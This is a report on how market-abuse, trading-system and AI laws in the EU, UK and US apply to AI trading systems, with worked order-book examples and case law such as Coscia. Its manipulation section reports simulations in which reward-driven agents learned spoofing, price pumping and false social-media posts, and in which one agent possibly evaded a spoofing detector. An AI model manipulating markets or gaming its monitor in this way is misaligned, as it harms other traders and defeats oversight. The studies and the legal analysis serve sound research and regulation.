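# Regulating AI trading systems in financial markets: stability, accountability and disclosure

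## How AI systems trade and which rules already cover them

An AI trading system is a computer program that helps to buy and sell shares, bonds, currencies or derivatives, and whose decisions come at least partly from a model learned from data. It is a form of algorithmic trading, in which a program decides some or all features of an order, such as its timing, price or size. Lim, Singh and Stobo (2025) note in *Regulatory Considerations Regarding Accelerated Use of AI in Securities Markets* that algorithmic trading goes back several decades and that much of what is now called AI in finance existed earlier as statistical modelling. More recently, some models have begun to choose orders themselves, and large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and can read news, reason in words and call software tools, could in principle run a whole trading strategy.

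Much of the law on trading developed when a person chose each order or a programmer wrote the rule that chose it. A model that learns how to trade from data fits neither description well. Regulators in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States therefore have to work out how their rules on honest dealing and market stability apply to such models, and who is responsible for the models' effects on prices.

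### The order book

Most shares and futures trade through an order book, which is an exchange's running list of orders that have not yet found a counterparty. Each entry (a limit order) gives a quantity and the worst price its owner will accept. Suppose the book for one share looks like this:

| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | £10.05 | 1,000 |
| Sell | £10.03 | 500 |
| Sell | £10.02 | 300 |
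| Buy | £10.00 | 400 |
| Buy | £9.99 | 600 |

The best buying price is £10.00 and the best selling price is £10.02. The gap of 2 pence is the spread, and the midpoint, £10.01, is often used as "the price". A pension fund then sends an order to buy 1,000 shares at once, at whatever prices are available in the order book. It buys 300 shares at £10.02, 500 at £10.03 and 200 at £10.05, paying £10,031 in total. The cheapest remaining offer is now £10.05, so the midpoint has risen to £10.025. The order alone moved the price, without any new information about the company.

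Market makers are firms that keep both buy and sell orders in the order book. They earn the spread when they buy at £10.00 and sell at £10.02, but they risk the price falling while they hold the shares. If a single market maker had posted the 400-share buy order and the two cheapest sell orders above, and had cancelled all three just before the fund's order arrived, the fund would have paid £10.05 for every share, or £19 more in total. The spread would have been 6 pence instead of 2. Liquidity is how easily traders can buy or sell an asset in quantity without moving its price much. In a market like this one, it consists largely of orders that traders can cancel within a fraction of a second.

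Other traders also use the order book to judge demand. A buy order for 5,000 shares at £9.99 would look like strong demand even if its owner meant to cancel it before anyone could sell to him, a practice traders call spoofing.

### What the model decides

The name of a technique is a poor guide to how a trading system can affect a market. *AI in Trading* (2026) is a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private body through which firms in wholesale markets set their own standards. It places techniques on a spectrum from ordinary regression through decision trees and deep learning to generative AI, and does not define where "AI" begins. It attributes the risk to the scope and complexity of the task a model performs, which is a good reason to sort trading systems by what the model decides. Sorting them this way gives four kinds.

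A fixed-rule algorithm follows rules a programmer wrote and contains no learned model, so anyone with the code can work out what it will do next. A fund that wants to buy 100,000 shares without pushing the price up as in the example can use a program that splits the order across the day in proportion to the usual trading volume, so that the fund pays close to the day's average price.

A forecasting model produces a number, and a person or a fixed rule acts on it. Say a model predicts that the midpoint will reach £10.04 within a minute, and the rule is to buy whenever the forecast exceeds the best selling price by more than 1 penny. The best selling price is £10.02, 2 pence below the forecast, so the program buys the 300 shares offered at that price. The model can be badly wrong, but the rule limits the effect of its errors. FMSB's example is the order-slicing program just described, in which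 learned models forecast price and volume and conventional code still slices the order.

In a reinforcement-learning system the model chooses the order. At each step the program observes a situation *s* (the state of the book, its own holdings, the time left), takes an action *a* (say, offer 200 shares at £10.03) and receives a reward *r*, such as profit less a penalty for holding too much stock. Over many thousands of rounds, mostly in simulation, it comes to favour the actions that paid. What it learns is a policy π, a mapping from situations to actions, and training pushes the policy towards the highest expected total reward:

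E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here γ is a number slightly below 1, which makes later rewards count for slightly less than earlier ones. The designer writes the reward but not the policy, so the program can adopt any behaviour that raises the reward and that nothing in the set-up penalises or blocks. FMSB describes a hypothetical system that is trained to get orders filled well and learns that placing large orders on the other side of the book, then quickly cancelling them, helps it do this.

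An LLM agent starts from an instruction in ordinary language, such as to keep a portfolio within a risk limit and look for underpriced retail shares. It reads filings and news, and calls tools that fetch prices and, if its owner has connected one, a tool that places orders. It is slower than the other kinds of system and cannot compete where microseconds matter, but it can draw on almost any written information and revise its plan as it goes. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) calls this sort of system "agentic" AI, which it describes as taking autonomous action towards set goals by using tools, learning from feedback and adapting to its surroundings.

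Some systems are awkward to classify. In another of FMSB's illustrations, a currency dealer uses an LLM to turn news and central-bank documents into a market sentiment score, which feeds a price forecast. The LLM is too slow to be used any closer to order placement. It contributes only to the forecast, but a supervisor who counted "firms using LLMs in trading" would group this dealer with one whose LLM sends orders. A smart order router is harder to classify. It chooses the exchange for an order and may split the order among several. If a learned model makes that choice, the router is an AI trading system because it decides a feature of the order, even though it does not decide whether to buy.

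A reinforcement-learning system or LLM agent is a trading agent if it pursues a goal over many steps and can place orders without a person approving each one. Most of the unsettled legal questions concern trading agents.

### How far each kind is in use

Trading firms routinely use fixed rules and forecasts. According to FMSB, many firms rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions. Its members most often cite using AI as an input to a larger system, such as a price forecast, a measure of liquidity or an estimate of how likely a client is to accept a quote. The Bank of England had similarly found in April 2025 that firms in very liquid markets already used established techniques such as decision trees to improve the predictions behind their algorithms. FMSB's review says that in many cases firms had deployed learned models for routing and splitting orders at scale before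 the recent advances in AI.

Investment managers, who decide what to hold over weeks or years, use AI mostly for research. In a 2024 survey of 150 managers by the consultancy Mercer, whose results Lim and colleagues reproduce, 40% used AI to analyse large data sets and 32% to generate ideas, while 25% used it in investment decisions and 29% did not use it in the investment process.

There is much less evidence about systems that choose orders. In April 2025 the Bank of England judged that autonomous AI trading models did "not yet appear to be in widespread production". It also cited an International Monetary Fund finding that more than half of the patents filed by high-frequency and algorithmic trading firms now relate to AI, though patents are evidence of research and only weak evidence of what firms use to trade. Ten months later FMSB wrote that AI models in trading are not standalone or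 fully autonomous, and that it did not believe firms were using generative AI in direct trading. It described a separate layer of non-AI checks between the model and the market, such as a cap on order size.

The FMSB review is based on conversations with members, so it gives no count of firms or trading volume, and those members have an interest in its conclusion that AI in trading shows no clear need for a separate regulatory framework. FMSB also does not consider a system fully autonomous if humans supervise it and can interrupt it. Under that test, a reinforcement-learning program that sets thousands of quotes an hour inside fixed limits while a trader watches a screen would count as supervised, but it would still be a trading agent because nobody approves the individual orders. Systems that FMSB says are not fully autonomous could therefore have a good deal of discretion over orders,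 and FMSB does not say how much they have.

A newer source is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey on the subject that the Bank has run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's regulator of market conduct. It appeared on 26 October 2026. As DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports, 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full version, which contained the detailed questions on agents. The answers of those 105 firms were as follows:

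| What the agents may do | Share of full-survey respondents |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy (a person must approve certain actions) | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy (start and carry out actions with limited human involvement in real time) | 2% |

A firm can appear in more than one row. Two per cent of 105 is about two firms.

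These figures cover all financial services, including insurers and retail banks, not just trading. The most common agents were tools for office productivity and writing code, so a firm whose agent edits software within set permissions could count towards the 46% without using agents in trading. Even including plans for the coming year, at most 9% of firms foresaw letting agents carry out trades, start payments, sign off decisions about customers or do similarly sensitive work, which makes 9% an upper limit for trading. Jakubowski (2026), writing for the derivatives trade press in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, also concluded that use in autonomous trading and execution remains limited.

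凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times story, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own. How much this restricts them depends on what counts as deciding. A firm that uses a fixed rule to buy automatically based on a machine-learning model's forecast could truthfully make the same claim.

The sources agree that machine-learned forecasts are common and that agents that trade at their own discretion are rare among regulated firms. However, these are self-reports from institutions, so neither the survey nor the FMSB review covers people at home who connect an LLM to a brokerage account. The findings may also soon be out of date, since 14% of the full-survey respondents had no agents yet but planned to introduce them within twelve months.

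### The four bodies of law

Four overlapping bodies of law cover AI trading, and three of them are older than the current technology. No major jurisdiction has a single code for it.

| Body of law | What it protects | Whom it binds | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market abuse | Honest prices and fair use of information | Anyone who trades or passes on inside information, whether a firm or a person | EU: national regulators. UK: FCA. US: Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and, for crimes, the Department of Justice |
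| Trading systems and market access | Orderly markets, against faulty or runaway orders | Firms that trade by algorithm, brokers that carry their orders, exchanges | EU: national regulators. UK: FCA. US: SEC, CFTC and the industry's self-regulatory bodies |
| Macroprudential powers | The financial system as a whole | Chiefly other regulators and, through them, firms | UK: Financial Policy Committee. US: Financial Stability Oversight Council. EU: national authorities, with the European Systemic Risk Board issuing warnings and recommendations |
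| General AI law | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Those who develop AI systems and those who use them | EU: national authorities and the European Commission |

Market-abuse law covers manipulation, insider dealing and unlawful disclosure of inside information. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation dates from 2014, and the UK kept a version of it after leaving the EU. The main American statutes are the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and the Commodity Exchange Act. The EU regulation mentions algorithmic strategies among the means of manipulation, but none of these laws singles out machine-learning models. The laws still apply to a firm that lets a program choose its orders. Whether the program's conduct meets the legal test is harder to determine, especially in the United States, where liability often depends on state of mind.

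Rules on trading systems aim to prevent harm by requiring tests, limits and a means of stopping the system. In the EU, the MiFID II directive and a technical standard called RTS 6 place these duties on the investment firm that runs the algorithm. The SEC's Market Access Rule of 2010 places them on the broker whose connection carries orders to an exchange, so an American hedge fund that is not a broker is subject to them only indirectly, through its broker. A single securities regulator oversees both market abuse and trading systems in India (the Securities and Exchange Board of India) and in China (the China Securities Regulatory Commission).

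Macroprudential policy exists because, as the Bank of England's 2025 paper explains, the way firms behave together after a shock can threaten stability even when each firm manages its own risks well. In the UK, this task falls to the Bank's Financial Policy Committee. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), which goes to Parliament under the Bank of England Act 1998, describes the committee's job as identifying, monitoring and acting to remove or reduce systemic risks. The committee cannot fine traders, but it makes recommendations and, within limits set by Parliament, gives directions to the regulators that can. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the committee considered the use of agentic AI in systemically important functions still limited, and called for safeguards to increase as firms give such systems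 more authority.

Of the existing rules, general AI laws apply least to trading. The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for a list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance but not trading. Neither the UK nor the United States has a comparably broad AI law.

The order book above shows how each of the four would apply. Suppose a bank's reinforcement-learning system keeps posting 5,000-share buy orders at £9.99 and cancelling them. Under market-abuse law, the issue is whether those orders gave other traders a false signal. Under the rules on trading systems, it is whether the bank tested the program properly and could have stopped it, so the bank may be at fault even if nobody was misled. The AI Act would add almost nothing to these rules. The Financial Policy Committee would have little interest in one bank's system but would be very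 concerned if twenty banks' systems had learned to do the same.

British officials have differed in emphasis on how well existing rules suit trading agents. The FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, said the regulator would apply existing rules to agentic AI, including the regime that makes named senior managers answerable, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), a Reuters story mainly about consumer banking. The Bank of England has been less settled. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, its deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden (2026), rejected the charge by Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. But she also said in a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", as Banking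 Exchange reported in *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*.

Rusu and Breeden disagree less than they seem to. Rusu argues that a duty on a firm or a manager applies whatever tool the firm uses. Breeden is concerned about the safeguards, many of which assume that a person is involved at some point between the decision and the market. In November 2026 the FCA supplied some of the missing detail in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out what it expects of firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to develop or deploy agentic products in financial services.

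## Market manipulation when no person intended it

Market manipulation is conduct that misleads other traders about supply, demand or price, or that pushes a price to an artificial level. Legislators had deliberate manipulators in mind, so US law depends mostly on scienter, the intent (or in some cases recklessness) that a regulator or prosecutor has to prove. Civil law in the EU and the UK depends mostly on the effect of the orders. The two approaches usually lead to the same result when a person devised the scheme, but they can lead to different results when a program learned it from its reward.

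### A market maker rewarded only for profit

In the example of the bank whose reinforcement-learning system posts and cancels 5,000-share buy orders, the system is a market maker that has bought 500 shares at £10.00 and now offers them at £10.03. Another trader offers 300 shares at £10.02, so those will sell first. Buyers are bidding for 400 shares at £10.00 and 600 at £9.99.

The system adds a buy order for 5,000 shares at £9.99. This raises visible demand from 1,000 shares to 6,000, so other firms' programs, which forecast prices from the order book, predict that the price will rise. They buy the 300 shares at £10.02 and then the system's 500 at £10.03. The system makes £15 and cancels the large order less than a second after posting it.

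Two hundred such rounds a day for 60 trading days come to £180,000. Fewer than 1% of the large orders trade, because the learned policy cancels them as soon as someone starts selling to the buyers at £10.00, who are ahead in the queue. The developers rewarded the system only for profit. They tested it for losses but never looked at its cancellations. In this hypothetical case, the bank also runs the same system in American shares and futures, with similar results.

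| Rule | What the authority must prove | The bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| US Securities Exchange Act, section 9(a)(2) | A series of transactions that creates apparent activity or moves the price; a purpose of inducing others to trade | Fails on purpose |
| Same Act, section 10(b), with SEC Rule 10b-5 | A manipulative or deceptive device; a connection to a purchase or sale; scienter | Fails on scienter, unless someone was reckless |
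| US Commodity Exchange Act, anti-spoofing clause | A bid or offer on a regulated market; intent to cancel it before execution | Fails on intent |
| CFTC Rule 180.1 | A manipulative device or fraud connected to a swap, commodity or future; intent or recklessness | Depends on recklessness |
| CFTC Rule 180.2 | Ability to influence the price; an artificial price; causation; specific intent | Fails on specific intent |
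| Market Abuse Regulation, Article 12 (EU and UK versions) | An order or other behaviour that gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal, or that secures an artificial price | Probably succeeds |
| Criminal manipulation in the EU and the UK | Broadly similar conduct, plus intent | Fails on intent |

The Supreme Court held in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) that negligence is not enough for liability under section 10(b). Appeals courts have since accepted recklessness, which they define as an extreme departure from ordinary care in the face of a danger so obvious that the defendant must have known of it. The bank's developers were certainly incurious, but whether they were reckless depends on how well known the danger was when they released the system.

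The anti-spoofing clause, which Congress added in 2010, bans "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Industry commenters asked for a further requirement of manipulative intent, but the CFTC (2013) refused in its guidance on the clause. The government must therefore prove an intent to cancel, but not an intent to move the price. The guidance requires scienter "beyond recklessness", in a passage quoted in *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Oystacher et al*. The bank's developers knew that their market maker, like others, would cancel most of its orders. But no one at the bank placed an order intended to be cancelled before execution, or told the program to place one.

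The CFTC has two manipulation rules, both from 2011. Rule 180.1 copies the SEC's anti-fraud rule, covers reckless conduct and does not require an artificial price. Rule 180.2 is the traditional offence, which requires both intent and an artificial price. Even with proof of intent, the CFTC would struggle to show that a move of a penny or two lasting less than a second produced an artificial price.

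Article 12 does not generally require intent. Its examples of manipulation include placing and cancelling orders by "algorithmic and high-frequency trading strategies" in a way that gives a misleading signal. A firm can avoid liability by showing both that it had legitimate reasons and that it followed a market practice the regulator has formally accepted. Showing that a program devised the strategy meets neither condition. The English Court of Appeal interpreted an earlier British rule similarly in 2010, holding in a case involving the broker Winterflood that the regulator need not prove a purpose of misleading the market. The degree of fault still affects the size of the penalty.

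The bank's best defence in London or Frankfurt would be that the signal was true, because anyone could have sold 5,000 shares at £9.99 while the order stood. The trading record is fairly strong evidence against this, since the policy withdrew the order whenever a sale became likely. But the EU's list of indicators describes spoofing as involving orders with "no intention to be executed", so a regulator still needs some concept of intent to explain what made the signal false.

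The case would be different if the exchange queried the cancellations in the seventh week, a compliance officer read the order log, and the bank left the system running. A person would then know what the orders do. Recklessness would be easy to argue under section 10(b) and Rule 180.1, and a prosecutor could argue that the bank had adopted the program's cancellations as its own plan. The American and European rules therefore differ most before anyone has examined the orders.

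### What proved intent in *Coscia*

The leading American spoofing case also concerned a program, although a much simpler one. In 2011 Michael Coscia, a futures trader, commissioned two programs to trade for him. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), in which the Seventh Circuit upheld his conviction and 36-month sentence, describes one round of trading in copper futures. Coscia offered to sell five contracts at 32755, slightly above the market. His program then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750, and the five contracts sold. Next it placed an order to buy five contracts at 32750, along with large sell orders totalling 184 contracts. The price fell, the small order filled and the program cancelled the large ones.

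The round took about two-thirds of a second and gained one price step on five contracts of 25,000 pounds of copper each, or $62.50 in total. Coscia's programs repeated the process tens of thousands of times in about ten weeks and made $1.4 million.

Part of the evidence came from trading records. On another exchange, where he used the same method, 52% of his small orders filled but only 0.5% of his 24,814 large ones traded. His average displayed order was about 16 times the size of his average filled order, while other traders' ratios ranged from 0.91 to 2.64. The bank's system would leave very similar records.

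The rest of the evidence concerned the program's design. Its programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". The program cancelled large orders after a set time (usually milliseconds), when any part of a large order filled, or when the small order filled completely. When the CFTC asked Coscia why only the large orders had such conditions, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed." In a passage quoted by the law firm Perkins Coie, the court said of the program's parameters, "Read together, these parameters clearly indicate an intent to cancel".

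That answer was weak coming from Coscia because he had commissioned the program. The bank's developers could give the same answer truthfully. Their system may cancel orders under almost the same conditions, but it learned those conditions in training, so they don't show what any person wanted. A prosecutor would have the trading statistics but no witness like Jeremiah Park, the programmer who testified about what Coscia had asked him to build.

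The court also had to explain why the clause does not make ordinary market making a crime. According to Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge*, the court distinguished spoofing from orders that a trader designs to trade under some conditions and plans to cancel under others. Because this distinction depends on how the order was designed, it is easier to apply to code a person wrote than to a learned policy.

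Later case law has widened the charges available for spoofing but still requires intent. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the same court held in *United States v. Smith*, decided on 20 August 2025, that spoofing by three former JPMorgan traders was fraud. Fraud requires an intent to defraud, so the ruling helps prosecutors pursue people who spoof, but it doesn't help when a system learned to spoof without anyone intending it.

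### Learning agents that found manipulation in simulated markets

Evidence that a profit-seeking program can learn to manipulate a market comes from simulations. Early models only partly addressed whether this can happen. Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, used reinforcement learning to study what encourages traders to spoof, but their model already included the manipulative actions. Wang and Wellman, in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, simulated a market in which some traders ignore the order book and others use it to predict prices. Spoofing can directly fool only the second group, so it depends on there being enough of them.

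Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, went further and let an agent find the strategy. His simulated exchange had 500 traders who bid more or less at random around private valuations, 500 who traded when the price departed from their valuation, and 10 fast traders who predicted short-term moves from the order book. The learning agent could buy immediately, place a buy order slightly below the market, refresh that order, cancel it, sell, or do nothing. Its reward was realised profit minus a small charge for each message to the exchange. Byrd trained the agent for ten simulated days and measured its results over ten more.

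To measure spoofing, one researcher trained a neural network that reads 20 consecutive actions and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The training examples came from a spoofing program he had written by hand.

| Trader | Mean daily profit | Mean detector score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, honest | $517 | 0.000 |
| Fixed rules, spoofing | $48,627 | 0.842 |
| Learning agent that cannot cancel | $405 | 0.000 |
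| Learning agent with all six actions | $61,764 | 0.755 |
| Same agent, detector lowers the odds of suspect actions | $21,871 | 0.043 |
| Same agent, detector reduces the reward | $19,987 | 0.072 |

The unrestricted agent made its profit with orders of 2,500 shares. With 1,500-share orders, it made $120,997 a day, more than Byrd's original hand-written spoofer did. Most of the money came from the ten fast traders. Nobody had told the agent to spoof, so this is close to the bank's case.

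The simulation was less like a real market. The agent could send buy orders while it already held its full quantity of shares, when such orders have little use except as a signal. It had only six actions to choose from, which made the strategy easy to find. It also reached the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, while the fastest of its victims needed 21 microseconds, over 600 times as long. Those victims never learned to distrust the order book, as real trading firms would, and a real exchange would soon have questioned the agent's trading.

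The remedy in the last two rows is promising, but it may not have eliminated manipulation. With the detector's guidance, the agent still earned about 40 times as much as the honest traders. The ten order-book traders lost about $85,000 a day, compared with less than $2,000 when the other trader was honest. The agent may have found a lawful strategy that the simpler traders had missed, or it may equally have learned a form of manipulation that the detector scored low. Byrd acknowledges that the method can inhibit only behaviour that the detector recognises.

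Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, studied a different scheme, in which a trader buys to push the price up and then sells at the higher price. Their market has no order book. An order of size *v* (negative for a sale) moves the price permanently by

f(v) = θ · sign(v) · |v|^δ, with θ = 0.0001 and δ = 0.1

and the trader pays a further temporary cost of κ*v* per unit, with κ = 0.0003. Because δ is far below 1, small orders move the price nearly as much as large ones. An order for 0.07 units has 77% of the effect of an order for one unit. A trader can therefore push the price up with a series of tiny purchases, at almost no temporary cost, and then sell everything at the raised price. The agent had 21 steps and had to start and finish with no holdings. After 500 rounds of training it bought for 20 steps and sold everything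 in the last.

At the two lower levels of volatility, the agent made a small but statistically significant profit. At the middle level, it also beat a conventional method that was given the right formula and had to estimate the parameters from the same number of samples. But neither the agent nor any other method made a significant profit at the highest level, which Tsaknaki and colleagues had derived from data on Microsoft's shares and which was five to eight times as volatile as the profitable settings.

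The agent's pattern of a long run of purchases followed by one sale owes much to the set-up, so it is unclear how much the agent discovered. The reward formula credits it with price times quantity at each step, so buying is rewarded immediately, and the rule that holdings must return to zero forces the sale at the end. Reversing the sign makes the agent sell first and buy back last. The paper points out this link between the reward and the direction of trade. The agent still had to learn how much to trade.

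Manipulation can work through social media posts as well as through orders. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, gave a reinforcement-learning agent control of a small language model that wrote social media posts about a share. The agent chose how many shares to trade and, separately, how positive or negative the post should be. A second program read the posts, classified their mood and traded accordingly. Both traded in a simulated exchange that replayed real Nasdaq orders for nine securities over five days.

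The agent made an average of $803 a day when it could post, about 50% more than the $533 it made when it could not, and its profit rose in seven of the nine securities. It had no information about what its "sentiment" output meant and found only that some settings were profitable. The result is only suggestive. Daily profits varied widely (the standard deviation was above $1,300 for most of the securities, with 20 trials each), Byrd measured them on the same data the agent had trained on, and the program that read the posts could not learn to ignore them.

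The posts also contained falsehoods, including a claim that someone was unloading 10,000 shares within minutes. Article 12 would apply a different test here, because spreading false information is manipulation only if the person "knew, or ought to have known" that it was false. So even in the EU, an agent's owner is judged without regard to fault for its orders, but under something like a negligence test for its posts.

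Another target of manipulation is the benchmark, a published reference price, often calculated from recent trades, that determines payments on other contracts. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) simulated a trader with outside contracts tied to a benchmark and trained some of its strategies by deep reinforcement learning. The manipulator did worse on its trades in the market but more than made up for it on its outside contracts. The other traders in the market also did worse, and anyone on the opposite side of the outside contracts would have lost. The experiment is weaker evidence about unintended manipulation, because the trader's incentive to manipulate was part of the design. But a bank could create the same incentive without noticing if it rewarded a trading agent for the profit of a whole portfolio that included contracts tied to a benchmark.

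Together, the experiments are strong evidence that reward-driven learning can produce manipulation, but they do not measure how often it does so in real markets. The simulated victims mostly do not adapt, replayed orders cannot react to the agent, and no surveillance department monitored the agents. On the other hand, real firms search for strategies with far more computing power and data than the researchers had.

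### The argument that intent-based law leaves a gap

Several legal scholars saw the problem before the best of these experiments existed. Scopino raised it for futures in *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?* (2015). Yadav's *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016), Fletcher's *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (2021) and Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl's *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (2021) developed it further. They emphasise different things, but their shared argument is roughly this:

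1. Liability for manipulation requires a person who intended to mislead or to move prices, or who was reckless about it.
2. A program cannot have intent in the legal sense, so a human being must supply it.
3. A learning system can adopt a manipulative policy that no human being chose.
4. Its developers may be unable to foresee that policy or to recognise it in the trained model, in which case they are not reckless either.
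5. So some manipulation harms other traders and makes nobody liable, which weakens the incentive to prevent it.

The claim about intent is sound as law, and the simulations support the view that a system can come to manipulate markets without anyone choosing it. The opening premise is too broad, because it describes most American rules and European criminal law but not Article 12. Even American law has an exception that the argument tends to omit. Under *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the SEC can enforce parts of section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 on proof of negligence, including a ban on practices that operate as a fraud on buyers. The SEC could plead a violation of that ban here, since the bank sold shares at £10.03 to buyers whom its own orders had misled. The CFTC has no equally convenient provision for futures.

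Article 12 also leaves some questions open in Europe. Azzutti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, sorts cases by human involvement: AI as the victim of manipulation, traditional unintended consequences, conscious misuse by people, and misconduct by an autonomous system. For autonomous misconduct, he finds the EU's prohibitions uncertain and its liability and enforcement system still too fragmented.

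Most of the disagreement is about foreseeability. In 2016 a developer could plausibly say that nobody expected a profit-maximising program to reinvent spoofing. That argument is weaker now, because Byrd published his result in 2022 and FMSB used learned spoofing as an illustration in 2026. A developer who rewards a program only for profit, permits free cancellation of orders and never checks how the program trades is ignoring a documented danger. The model's opacity is also less of an excuse than it sounds, because a developer can see that large orders trade 0.5% of the time and small ones 52% without interpreting the neural network.

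Foreseeability is a stronger defence for forms of manipulation without a known signature. Azzutti discusses manipulation across assets and markets and "hybrid" forms. An agent might, for example, trade one share in order to move an option on an index, and each log on its own could look ordinary. (Joint conduct by several firms' systems raises separate difficulties and belongs with collusion.)

The gap therefore exists but is narrower than the argument implies. It is widest under the anti-spoofing clause, where even gross recklessness is not enough for liability, and for unfamiliar strategies before anyone has noticed them. A firm that escapes a manipulation charge may still have broken the rules on trading systems.

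### Changing the mental element

In October 2026 the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said that the pace of AI-driven technological change had magnified the risks of market abuse, according to Investment Week's *FCA chief* (2026). The FCA already has an offence based on effects, so changing the mental element is a more pressing question in the United States. The CFTC may be able to make some of that change without Congress. Its 2013 guidance notes that the 2010 law also lets it write rules against any other practice that is "disruptive of fair and equitable trading". However, a court might object to a rule that reinstated what Congress had left out of the spoofing clause.

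The smallest change would be to make recklessness in deployment enough for liability. A firm that released a learning system without checking for well-known forms of manipulation would then be liable even if nobody foresaw the particular orders. Rule 180.1 arguably covers this already. But American courts require recklessness to be very close to knowledge, so a firm that ran the customary tests and saw nothing would escape liability, and a firm that never checked might be better off than one that saw a warning sign and misjudged it.

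Negligence would deal with that problem, because a firm that fails to look when a careful firm would have looked is liable. Section 17(a) and the EU's test for false information show that financial law can work with such a standard. Yadav objects that nobody knows what reasonable care means for programs that adapt and can go wrong even when firms are careful, so judges would set the standard with hindsight. Byrd suggests that regulators could recommend or require a set of detectors during training, as evidence of a good-faith effort. This might help, since it would at least tell firms what to do. But if regulators treat a low detector score as proof of care, firms will train towards low scores, and Byrd's results show how much profit, and how much loss to others, can remain after the score has dropped.

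Strict liability would remove the need to prove fault. The idea has some precedent, since WilmerHale's *CFTC Staff Finalizes Guidance on Anti-Disruptive Trading Practices* warned traders that they could break some of the 2010 prohibitions without any finding of intent. One is the ban on violating bids and offers, for instance by buying at a price above the lowest available offer. The CFTC had proposed to treat this as an offence regardless of intent. Such a rule is workable because a single trade is enough to show the breach, whereas a cancelled order shows very little.

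Suppose an honest market maker posts the same 5,000-share buy order at £9.99 and wants the shares, but cancels half a second later because the company has issued a profit warning. In between, its offer at £10.03 happens to sell. To an observer, this round looks identical to one of the bank's. If the market maker risks a fine each time, it will post smaller orders or none. Everyone who needs to trade would then pay more, as the pension fund in the earlier example would have done without the market maker's orders. The Futures Industry Association made a similar complaint to the CFTC about the existing prohibitions, which it thought would cover legitimate trading that is "objectively indistinguishable" from the banned kind.

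An offence based on effects, like Article 12 or the "harm-centric" definition that Azzutti proposes, is more selective, because a cancellation must also cause harm or be likely to. But honest trading affects prices too. The pension fund's purchase was legitimate, yet it raised the midpoint by more than many spoofers do. Intent used to separate false signals from true ones, so an effects test needs some other way to do this.

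For a learned policy, there may be a substitute for proof of intent, because a firm can rerun its own model with one thing changed, which a regulator cannot do with a human trader. The bank could put its system back into a simulator and hide the system's large orders from the other traders, while still letting anyone who wants to sell trade against them. An honest market maker's large orders should still be worth placing, because they earn the spread when they trade, but the bank's would become worthless, because they made money only by being seen. Combined with the kind of pattern in fill rates that helped to convict Coscia, this result would be fairly good evidence of a false signal, and the test would not implicate a trader who cancelled because of a profit warning.

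The test would also be only as reliable as the simulator. If the simulated traders react too strongly to the order book, as Byrd's ten victims probably do, honest orders could look as though they profit from being seen. If they react too weakly, a spoofing policy would pass. The firm under investigation would usually own the best simulator of its trading, so the regulator would need access to the model and the means to run it independently.

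## Trading on inside information and on false data

The data a trading model uses can get its owner into trouble, as can the orders it sends. The owner may be guilty of insider dealing if the model trades on inside information. If someone plants false data for the model to find and it trades on that data, the owner is mainly a victim but may also have been careless.

### What counts as inside information

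EU law sets four conditions for inside information, which the Court of Justice of the European Union restated in *Finansinspektionen v Carnegie Investment Bank AB* (2026). The information must be precise, not yet public, and related, directly or indirectly, to a company that has issued securities or to the securities themselves. Its publication must also be likely to have a significant effect on their price, which means that a reasonable investor would probably use the information. The UK kept the same definition.

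Information can meet these conditions without looking like a tip. In *Carnegie*, a Swedish bank was selling shares in the games company Starbreeze that it held as security for a loan. It then received an email saying that Starbreeze's chief executive was on the company's insider list and could not sell. The email gave no reason and was a few minutes premature. According to Lewis Silkin's *CJEU confirms insider list notifications can constitute inside information* (2026), the Court considered being on the list neutral in itself, but held that the ban on selling implied bad news. The email could therefore be inside information, and the small error did not matter because the message was credible at the time.

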